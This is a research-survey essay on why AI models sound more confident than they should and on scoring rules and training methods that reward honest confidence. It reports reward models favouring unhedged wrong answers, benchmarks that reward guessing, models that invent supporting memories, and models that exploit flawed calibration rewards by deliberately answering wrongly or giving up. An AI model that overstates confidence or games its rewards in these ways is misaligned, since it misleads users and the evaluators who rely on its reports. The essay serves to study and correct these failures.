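A speaker who wants to be believed has a reason to say "probably" instead of "57%", because it is hard to show that "probably" was an exaggeration. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) tested whether people act on that reason in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*. The speakers in their experiments knew the truth, and their bonus depended on what the listener came to believe, so the motive is much easier to isolate than in an AI model.

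### Senders with a bonus at stake

In the first experiment, 500 Americans acted as senders. Each saw a slider showing the share of red balls in a box and described the chance of drawing a red one to a receiver, who couldn't see the slider. Half the senders wrote every message twice, once with a number ("The chance that you will draw a red ball is 57 percent") and once with a word from a menu of 13, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", then chose which one they preferred to send. The software sent the preferred version half the time and a randomly chosen one otherwise, so senders had a reason to take both versions seriously.

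The bonus rule changed from message to message. When the bonus depended on the receiver guessing the chance accurately, senders preferred the word only 14% of the time. They preferred it 35% of the time when the bonus depended on a high guess, and 40% when it depended on a low one. After adjusting for differences between senders and between boxes, a reason to persuade raised the use of words by 25 percentage points.

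Words are less precise than numbers, but they are also friendlier and take less thought. To isolate the effect of precision, Thaler and colleagues had the other half of the senders choose between a single number and a range ten points wide, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". The share preferring the range rose 30 points, from 22% to just over half. A range is as numeric as a single figure, so imprecision is probably the main attraction. If the true chance is 57%, a sender who says "between 55 and 65 percent" is telling the truth while leaving the receiver with much the same impression as the false "60 percent".

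Most senders gave honest numbers even when a false one could have earned them more. With a bonus for persuading, 26% of the numbers were more than three points off in the profitable direction, compared with about half of the words. To compare the two, the researchers asked each sender what number other people would attach to each word. Senders slanted neither the number nor the word in 48% of cases, both in 22%, only the word in 28% and only the number in 2%. Some of the slant in words is noise, because senders had only 13 words to choose from, which can't match every probability, and even those with a bonus for accuracy missed by a little. But noise doesn't explain why the extra slant came almost entirely from senders who then chose to send the word.

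Thaler and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since many people dislike lying but don't mind making a statement that is arguably true. The senders seemed to know what they were doing, as 84% said they would prefer words in real life if they wanted to make it easier to lie to someone. Those who were better with numbers also switched to words more readily when they had something to gain, so discomfort with numbers can't explain this.

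The receivers were easy to mislead.

| What the sender's bonus rewarded | Receiver's average error after a number | Receiver's average error after a word |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | 2.5 points | 8.7 points |
| A high or low guess | 12.9 points | 26.1 points |

Half of the receivers knew which bonus their sender had, but knowing this hardly helped them. They would have done better to shift their guesses against the sender's interest by about 6 points when the sender gave a number and 16 points when the sender gave a word.

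In the second experiment, Thaler and colleagues had 145 social scientists describe published results to 66 government policymakers. One result was that a letter raised health insurance enrollment by 1.2 percentage points. When their bonus depended on the policymaker estimating the effect accurately, the researchers preferred a word such as "modest" or "substantial" to a number 13% of the time. When it depended on a high estimate, they did so 41% of the time, and more often if the true effect was small. Researchers rewarded for high estimates overstated effects by 13% in numbers and 49% in words, compared with those rewarded for accuracy, and the policymakers' estimates were 22% higher. Thaler and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how often researchers face such incentives in their work.

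### What carries over to a model

The finding about receivers should apply to assistants, since the people who read their answers also tend to take words at face value. The finding about senders is less certain to apply, because it depends on a reluctance to state a false number, and there is no evidence that language models have this reluctance. Since training can inflate a model's percentages as well as its words, making an assistant use numbers might only make its exaggerations easier to detect, not rarer.

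The scores a model's answers receive in training and testing can push it toward sounding sure, even if the model has no wish to persuade and nobody at the company intended that effect.

### Raters who mark down hedges

Some of those scores are based on people's preferences. Developers show raters two replies to the same request, ask which is better, and train the reward model on their choices. Training can amplify a small bias in those choices. If raters prefer the version of an answer without "I think" 55% of the time, an accurate reward model will score that version slightly higher, and an assistant trained hard to get high scores will drop "I think" nearly every time.

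Raters can also miss errors in a confident answer. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared crowdworkers with more careful expert annotators on answers that varied in assertiveness. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors overall, and the gap was wider for assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in unassertive answers than in ordinary ones, although the experts found fewer. The unassertive answers tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes, so the crowdworkers were penalizing the tone.

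*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for the same bias in four collections of human preferences used to train an open reward model. Phrases expressing doubt appeared in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the chosen ones. Phrases expressing certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.9% against 2.7%. The raters therefore preferred plain statements, which readers take as confident anyway, to both hedges and explicit claims of certainty. The differences are small, and since these are counts from existing data, some hedged replies may have lost because they were worse in other ways.

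The reward model trained on these data had a much clearer preference. On simple questions about capital cities, its average score was 4.03 for plain answers, 0.82 for answers with a phrase of certainty, and −1.86 for answers with a phrase of doubt. Assistants of the time followed the same pattern. The original versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 expressed doubt more often than certainty, but the versions trained on human preferences expressed certainty more often.

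People don't always penalize hedged answers. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), human judges decided whether answers were correct. They were right 87.3% of the time when the answer had no hedge, whether or not it expressed certainty, and 87.0% of the time when it had one. Judging correctness depends less on taste than choosing the better of two replies does, so a developer might reduce the bias by asking raters separate questions about accuracy and style.

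### Newer reward models

These studies from 2023 and 2024 tested models that companies have long since replaced, but reward models still have the bias. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested favored replies with high stated confidence, to varying degrees. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) repeated this kind of test on five open reward models, including one that led a prominent ranking and the older model from *Relying on the Unreliable*.

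Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. A good reward model should follow the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec, which puts direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. All five models tested reversed the last two, significantly preferring direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it fell by 22.6% on average.

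The bias against hedging was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the activations for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, found the direction that separated them, and removed it before the reward model calculated its score. The corrected models scored direct answers higher on questions where they could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, and hedged answers higher where they couldn't. That is close to what a developer would want, and it suggests that the bias had been obscuring useful information about which answers were doubtful.

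The five models are open and have at most about 8 billion parameters. Leading companies rarely publish their reward models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models have the same flaw or the companies have already corrected it.

### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade test answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* found that model judges were biased against hedged answers, while human judges were almost unaffected. A test that uses such a model can penalize a correct answer for including an honest "I think".

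How much a confident tone sways a judge depends on the judge's instructions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two competing answers sound more assertive and measured how much this shifted the probability of the verdict. The shift was 4 to 11 percentage points with ordinary instructions, 8 to 14 points with instructions that led judges to reward qualities such as fluency and authority, and 2 points or less with the instructions that best limited the effect. Test designers can therefore reduce this bias by changing the instructions, without building a new judge.

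More capable judges aren't immune to biases of this kind. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among 12 judging biases and reports that even strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are highly susceptible to several of them. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a check with 500 pairs of answers, in which the wrong answer opens with a phrase like "It is definitively established that" and the right one with a phrase like "It is possible that". A judge that goes by tone will fail this check. But because the wording of both answers changes at once, the check can't show whether a judge favors confident wording or penalizes hedging.

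### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

A scoring rule can reward bluffing even when the judge applies it fairly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, April 2026) that such scoring is the main reason models still make up facts. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

They first explain where made-up facts come from. A model begins its training by learning to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show that writing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random but plausible falsehoods. If there are E plausible falsehoods in total, any language model can sort the pile by accepting each statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E. A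 falsehood that it wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the pile. But the model itself would write that falsehood with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much. Apart from some correction terms, which are usually small, this gives

share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of the pile it sorts wrongly

A model can learn correct spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't tell a true birthday from a false one unless the training text contains it. Under simplified assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

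This result applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training, before a developer has taught it to behave as an assistant. A model can still learn to avoid false answers by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't learn this well enough because the tests developers care about give no credit for that answer.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or no answer, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a birthday, where a blind guess has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Over 3,650 unknown birthdays, a model that always guesses would score about ten points more than one that always abstains, and would give about 3,640 wrong answers.

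Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards and found that nine give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help the user may get only 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

The scoring rule can change which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns give each model's score per 100 questions under two different rules.

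| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

The argument proves that the incentive exists, but not how strongly developers respond to it. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it abstains far more than o4-mini and is less accurate as a result. Companies evidently care about more than accuracy. Leaderboards plausibly keep models guessing, but nobody has tested this by changing the leaderboards.

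### Stating the penalty in the question

The usual remedy is to take points off for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. Answering then earns

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

on average. This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only if

p > L/(1 + L)

| Cost of a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
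|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A test can create the same incentive by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and abstaining t points, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above t. A reward of 0.75 points for abstaining therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version because it is easier to explain.

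Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some AI developers already do it. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. But the instructions for such tests normally omit the penalty, so it is unclear whether a model should give its best guess or answer only when it is nearly certain. The right level of caution also depends on the question, since a mistake about an elevator's weight limit is worse than a mistake about an acronym.

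Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which puts the scoring rule in the question. A prompt might state that right answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. They want the maintainers of popular benchmarks to add such rules to their existing questions, because separate tests for made-up facts rarely get onto leaderboards.

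An open rubric also makes ordinary accuracy fairer to a cautious model. GPT-5-mini had been losing points through caution rather than lack of knowledge. When the prompt told it that only right answers counted and that it should always guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction.

### Four models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 to find out whether open rubrics would reward a developer for reducing false answers. They used a simple consistency check, in which the model answers the question twice and compares the answers. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

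With no scoring rule in the prompt, the check had these effects (the shares of wrong answers follow from the published scores and are rounded):

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

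The check cut Gemini's wrong answers by two thirds, which most users would welcome. But it also lowered Gemini's accuracy by ten points, so the more truthful version would look much worse on an ordinary leaderboard. Accuracy fell for all four models.

The next table shows the average score per question when each wrong answer costs one point.

| Model | Rule not stated, no check | Rule not stated, with check | Rule stated, no check | Rule stated, with check |
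|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule improved every model's results, and adding the check improved them further. For Gemini and GPT-5, the check alone helped considerably more than the rule alone. Comparing two of their own answers could evidently have prevented many of these models' mistakes, more than the stated penalty did.

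Kalai and colleagues report that with open rubrics the check improved scores at every penalty, including zero. Since abstaining is pointless at zero penalty, they used a different check there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two points, which shows that a second attempt helps a little, but not that a model that abstains when in doubt would do well on an accuracy leaderboard.

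At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing to answer anything. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

### Whether models follow the rule

Kalai and colleagues treat the negative scores as a sign of overconfidence, but a model that accurately estimated its chances of being right could also get a negative score if it didn't follow the rule. The test can't separate these explanations, because it records only whether the model answered and whether the answer was right.

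*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tried to separate the effect of offering models the option to abstain from the effect of penalizing wrong answers, using 12 versions of four small open models. The prompts set confidence thresholds of 50%, 75%, 90% and higher, with larger penalties at higher thresholds. At 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed how often they abstained. The models were responding to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the size of the penalty.

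Moon also looked for decisions that no one following the rule consistently could make, such as declining a question at a 50% threshold but answering it at 90%. Without the extra line, one model did this on as many as 40% of its questions. In another test, Moon told the models the exact probability that an answer was right, then asked whether they would give that answer under the stated rule. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it perfectly, so these models failed to apply the threshold even when they didn't have to estimate the probability themselves.

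The failure may be partly due to model size, since the larger models in the *Nature* experiment did abstain more at higher thresholds. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalties were so extreme that the models should have declined most questions. Prompt wording may explain some of the disagreement. Kalai's prompts stated the probability below which a model should abstain, so the models didn't have to work it out from the penalty.

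*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found, however, that the confidence four models stated helped predict which questions they would later decline, even after the researchers accounted for another confidence measure that was better at identifying right answers. But a model can decline the questions it is least sure of and still decline too many or too few, or fail to adjust when the stakes change.

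A separate program can apply a confidence threshold when a model can't be trusted to do so. Moon asked each model in a new chat whether its answer was correct, converted the probability it gave to "correct" into an estimate of accuracy, and let a simple program decide whether to release the answer. This guarantees that raising the threshold never leads to more answers. At a 50% threshold, this method scored better than letting the models decide with the "I abstain" line. But at 75%, it did worse than the models' own decisions when Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another. A developer would have the same problem whenever users ask questions unlike those used to fit the conversion.

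### Training on the penalty

Developers can also build the penalty into the reward used to train the model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and minus a chosen penalty for a wrong answer. The suggested penalty is 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% and about 99%, respectively. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

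It is harder to train one model to adjust its caution to whatever penalty the prompt states. Moon cites earlier work in which models trained this way responded weakly or not at all to the stated threshold, and other work in which training produced a model that always abstained. Moon taught a small model to abstain at two thresholds, but it didn't follow new ones consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. After training on four thresholds, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often broke the rule used to train it.

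Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation, that users rarely specify how sure an assistant should be before it answers. A traveler asking about a passport won't mention a 75% confidence threshold. Even a model that abstains perfectly when a test states the penalty for wrong answers still has to estimate how much a wrong answer would matter in an ordinary chat.

The scoring also treats abstention as the only way to express doubt. If the passport has a 70% chance of arriving in time and an error loses three points, the highest-scoring reply is "I don't know". For a traveler deciding whether to pay for express service, "about 70%" is the useful answer, but it earns no credit. A correct answer also gets the same score whether the model is 76% or 99% confident. Kalai and colleagues would like future tests to reward phrases such as "I would guess". They defend withholding doubtful answers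 on the ground that some users ignore warnings, and a model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated.

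## Which evaluations make honest confidence the best policy?

Scoring the stated number itself would give credit for "about 70%", but only some scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward an assistant most, on average, for stating its true chance of being right.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a claim has a chance p of being true and an assistant states a confidence of q. Its Brier penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false, so the average penalty is

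p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The final term, p(1 − p), doesn't contain q, so the assistant can't change it by choosing another number. The term before it is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The assistant therefore gets its lowest average penalty by stating the true chance, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule.

Other rules look just as sensible but reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the plain distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 − q for a true claim and q for a false one. The average penalty is then

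p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is always at one end. The assistant should say 100% whenever p is above 50% and 0% whenever p is below 50%. For a passport with a 70% chance of arriving in time, the two rules give these averages:

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average distance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
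| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is lowest at the honest 70%, and the distance penalty at 100%.

### Rewarding right answers too

The Brier penalty can't be the whole reward, because a model can bring it down to zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on the Brier penalty alone gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero.

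They propose a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. RLCR gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty whether the answer is right or wrong:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states exactly that, its average reward is

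p − p(1 − p) = p²

If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average, one with a 70% chance scores 0.49, and one with a 90% chance scores 0.81. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The model therefore does best to pick the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance. If it stated 100% confidence in the 70% answer, it would gain 1 point seven times out of ten and lose 1 point the other three, averaging 0.40 instead of 0.49.

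Some other proper scoring rules, such as the *logarithmic score*, don't work in this formula. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. An honest answer with 50% confidence therefore scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. The honest answer scores higher on average only when it has more than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because its average for an honest model, p(1 − p), is always smaller than the p points the model earns on average for being right.

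Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds, then could either predict the next draw or pass by answering "−1" with 0% confidence. With the Brier reward, it predicted 34% of the draws correctly, with a calibration error of 2 points. With the logarithmic reward, it passed almost every time, so its accuracy and calibration error were both zero. The logarithmic reward doesn't always cause this failure. On ordinary questions, the model they trained with it got 59.5% right.

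### RLCR's results

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. To expose the model to uncertainty, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, and with a second model trained to estimate whether the ordinarily trained model's answers were right.

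| Method | HotpotQA: right | Calibration error | Discrimination | Six other tests: right | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 37 points | 50% | 53.9% | 46 points | 50% |
| Ordinary training plus second model | 63.0% | 7 points | 66% | 53.9% | 24 points | 58% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 69% | 56.2% | 21 points | 68% |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 26 points to 10. The comparison with ordinary training exaggerates RLCR's advantage, because the ordinary model wasn't trained to state its confidence. The second model is a fairer comparison. It nearly matched RLCR on HotpotQA but was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on the other tests.

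RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a number. The reward appears to matter more than the analysis. On HotpotQA, asking the ordinary model for an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 37 points to 34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 9 points without writing an analysis.

The method worked less well on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, reducing the HotpotQA error only from 36 points to 23. Even the original RLCR model was off by 21 points on unfamiliar tests, so a developer could not assume that good calibration on the training questions would carry over to questions about passports.

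### Scoring every number at once

RLCR scores only the number the model happens to write on each attempt. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that trained models still tend to use only a few different numbers, so their calibration curves have few points.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 when it is about to write its confidence. The penalty is

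sum over all numbers of (probability of writing the number) × (number ÷ 100 − correct)²

If the model's answer is wrong and it was equally likely to write "90" or "60", the penalty is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.585. This rule is also proper, because each number c has an average penalty of (c − p)² + p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the answer is correct, and the weighted average of these penalties is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to p.

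Training on HotpotQA alone reduced the average calibration error over five tests from 28 points to 11 for a Llama model, from 44 to 19 for a Ministral model, and from 38 to 29 for a Qwen model. The models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they stated their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low", although they had been trained only to state it as a number. This suggests that they learned something about their own accuracy, and not only which numbers to write. But the Qwen model's remaining error of 29 points is still far too large for users to rely on its stated confidence.

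### Comparing reward functions

In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026), Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out in general when a model gains by answering wrongly on purpose. They allow any reward f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and any reward g(c) for a wrong one. If reporting confidence honestly is already the best policy, an honest model gains from a better answer as long as f(c) is at least as large as g(c). The difference f(c) − g(c) grows as confidence rises, so checking confidence levels close to zero is enough.

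RLCR just passes this check, since right and wrong answers both score 0 at 0% confidence. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty to put more weight on calibration, a right answer at 0% confidence scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. An honest answer then beats a deliberately wrong one at 0% confidence only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

Tan and colleagues trained small models with different rewards to see whether the models would exploit such flaws. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA questions with some source paragraphs missing, and on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

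| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 63% | 21% | 53% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Right answers minus Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63% | 20% | 51% |
| Right answers minus double Brier penalty | 53% | 10% | 0% |
| Right answers minus logarithmic penalty | 20% | 2% | 0% |

With the flawed rewards, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where a deliberately wrong answer gains the most reward. Some models eventually answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That is an honest reply to a hard question, so part of the lost accuracy may do users little harm. But on DeepMath the model also gave up on easy problems, about half of which it could have solved.

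Meeting all of Tan and colleagues' conditions doesn't guarantee good results. A model trained with another reward that meets them, a mixture of the Brier and logarithmic scores, reached only 33% on the easy DeepMath problems.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards with the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose a model takes an open-rubric test at every confidence threshold t, and answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t). If each test has a weight of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong answer loses c², which is exactly RLCR's reward. Scoring a single stated confidence can therefore replace a whole series of tests with different penalties. Unlike a test with a single threshold, this reward also increases with the model's confidence in a right answer.

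The same family includes rewards that penalize overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and others that do the reverse. Models trained with these rewards mostly leaned toward understatement or overstatement as expected. The developer of a medical assistant could choose a reward that penalizes overstatement more, to encourage caution without rewarding dishonesty.

### What the reader believes

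None of these rewards depends on the words around the number. An assistant could write, "There's about a 70% chance it will arrive in time. The office is working quickly at the moment, so you can start packing." The 70% may be perfectly calibrated, but the traveler could still end up almost certain that it will arrive in time.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as calibrated if people who read its text then make calibrated estimates of the answers to related questions. Everything in the text counts, including numbers, hedges and details.

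Llama 2 7B, a small model, first wrote many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarized these into one paragraph, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and Llama learned to write such summaries directly. Llama was then trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated reader, which is given Llama's paragraph and a question and assigns probabilities to possible answers. Llama's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader assigns to the true answer.

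The logarithmic score doesn't reward deliberate errors here because it depends on the probability the reader gives to the true answer, rather than to whatever answer the model chose. A paragraph that leads the reader away from the truth always gets a lower reward. However, Band and colleagues couldn't use this score to evaluate the finished model, because real readers sometimes give the true answer a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite. They measured the readers' calibration error instead.

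People who read the trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated estimates than people who read text from a model trained only for accuracy, though the two models were about equally accurate. Results with simulated readers were similar, and the improvement carried over to science questions and biographies. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so this is evidence about people who rely entirely on the text.

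### Training with a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, train a model on whether a listener accepts its answers. The speaker model answers each trivia question ten times. A second model, the listener, decides whether to accept each answer from its phrasing. The researchers replace the answer itself with a blank, because the listener had trouble ignoring what it already knew. The outcomes then have this order:

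1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The speaker trains on pairs of its own answers and learns to prefer the higher-ranked kind. This teaches it to control its tone as well as explicit statements such as "I'm 90% sure". Models without this training had supported wrong answers with invented memories, such as seeing a film at the cinema.

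In a test with people, listeners accepted 32 wrong answers from the original model and 17 from the trained one, out of just under 80 answers from each model. They accepted 31 right answers from the original and 30 from the trained one. The result is promising, but only five people took part. Some of the improvement may also come from the trained model saying "I don't know" more often, as it did far more often in the automated tests. Those tests are weaker evidence because they used the same listener model as the training.

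The trained model sometimes sounded rude when it was right. Asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered "December" with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this off-putting.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) uses a listener reward to train a model to predict which of two images people prefer. The model gets a bonus if its reasoning makes an independent model more than 50% confident in the right image. Reasoning for the wrong image gets no bonus, however persuasive it is. In a chat assistant, this design would reward convincing explanations of right answers, but it would discourage convincing explanations of wrong answers no more than unconvincing ones.

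### Wording that matches the evidence

A developer can rewrite a model's answers instead of retraining it. Yeh and colleagues estimate how confident an answer sounds, correct that estimate using past answers known to be right or wrong, and look up hedges that convey the corrected level. A language model then works these hedges into the answer. On three sets of questions and five open models, the rewriting reduced calibration error by up to 58%. The readers were again language models, so people might not benefit as much.

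The benefit also depends on hedging in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI chose one. The participants usually couldn't see which piece the AI had chosen. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong choices and were no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones.

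The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong choices. People accepted 36% of the wrong choices and still accepted 74% of the right ones. But placing the hedges this way required knowing which choices were wrong, information an assistant doesn't have. When the researchers placed them according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely distinguished right from wrong choices, the hedges could do more harm than good. A developer therefore can't fix such a model by adding "I'm not sure" to its answers.

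### The tone-swap test

Changing an explanation's tone while keeping its content the same can show how much tone affects readers' beliefs. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) did this with 800 participants, who each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image and a short text. Some explanations were sound, and others left out a step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers randomly assigned each explanation a hedged, neutral or confident tone by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely", and checked that the swaps didn't change other features such as length.

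The confident tone lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with the neutral tone. It had almost no effect on whether they agreed with the judgment or said they trusted the system. That figure includes errors that participants reported in sound explanations, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms.

The choice of words to swap can affect the result of a tone-swap test. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three language models reviewed 504 research papers rewritten to sound more or less confident. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" from the confident versions significantly changed the scores of only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the emphatic versions higher. Adding emphasis to the heavily hedged versions lowered the scores from all three, perhaps because text that is both hesitant and emphatic reads badly. Evaluators should therefore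 check that each version reads naturally, and should not assume that one model's results predict another's.

### One complete evaluation

These methods can be combined into one evaluation.

1. Write new questions with settled answers, in roughly the proportions that users ask them, and keep them secret from the developer.
2. Ask them through the ordinary app and save each answer exactly as a user would see it. Include answers with no confidence statement. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model used no hedge in 67% of its answers, and only 59% of those were right.
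3. Score each stated number with RLCR's formula, so that both right answers and honest numbers pay.
4. Report accuracy, calibration and discrimination separately, and say whether the numbers are too high or too low.
5. Show the answers to people who don't know the truth. Ask them how likely each answer is to be right and, separately, how confident the assistant seems. Poelitz and colleagues asked both questions. If readers think the assistant sounds 90% sure but put the answer at 60%, they have noticed the tone and discounted it.
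6. Rewrite each answer in a cautious and an assured tone, keeping the claims, the stated number and the length the same, since longer answers are more convincing. Show each reader only one version of an answer.
7. Subtract a penalty for the gap between what readers believe and what is true. If a reader puts the chance at r, the penalty is (r − correct)².

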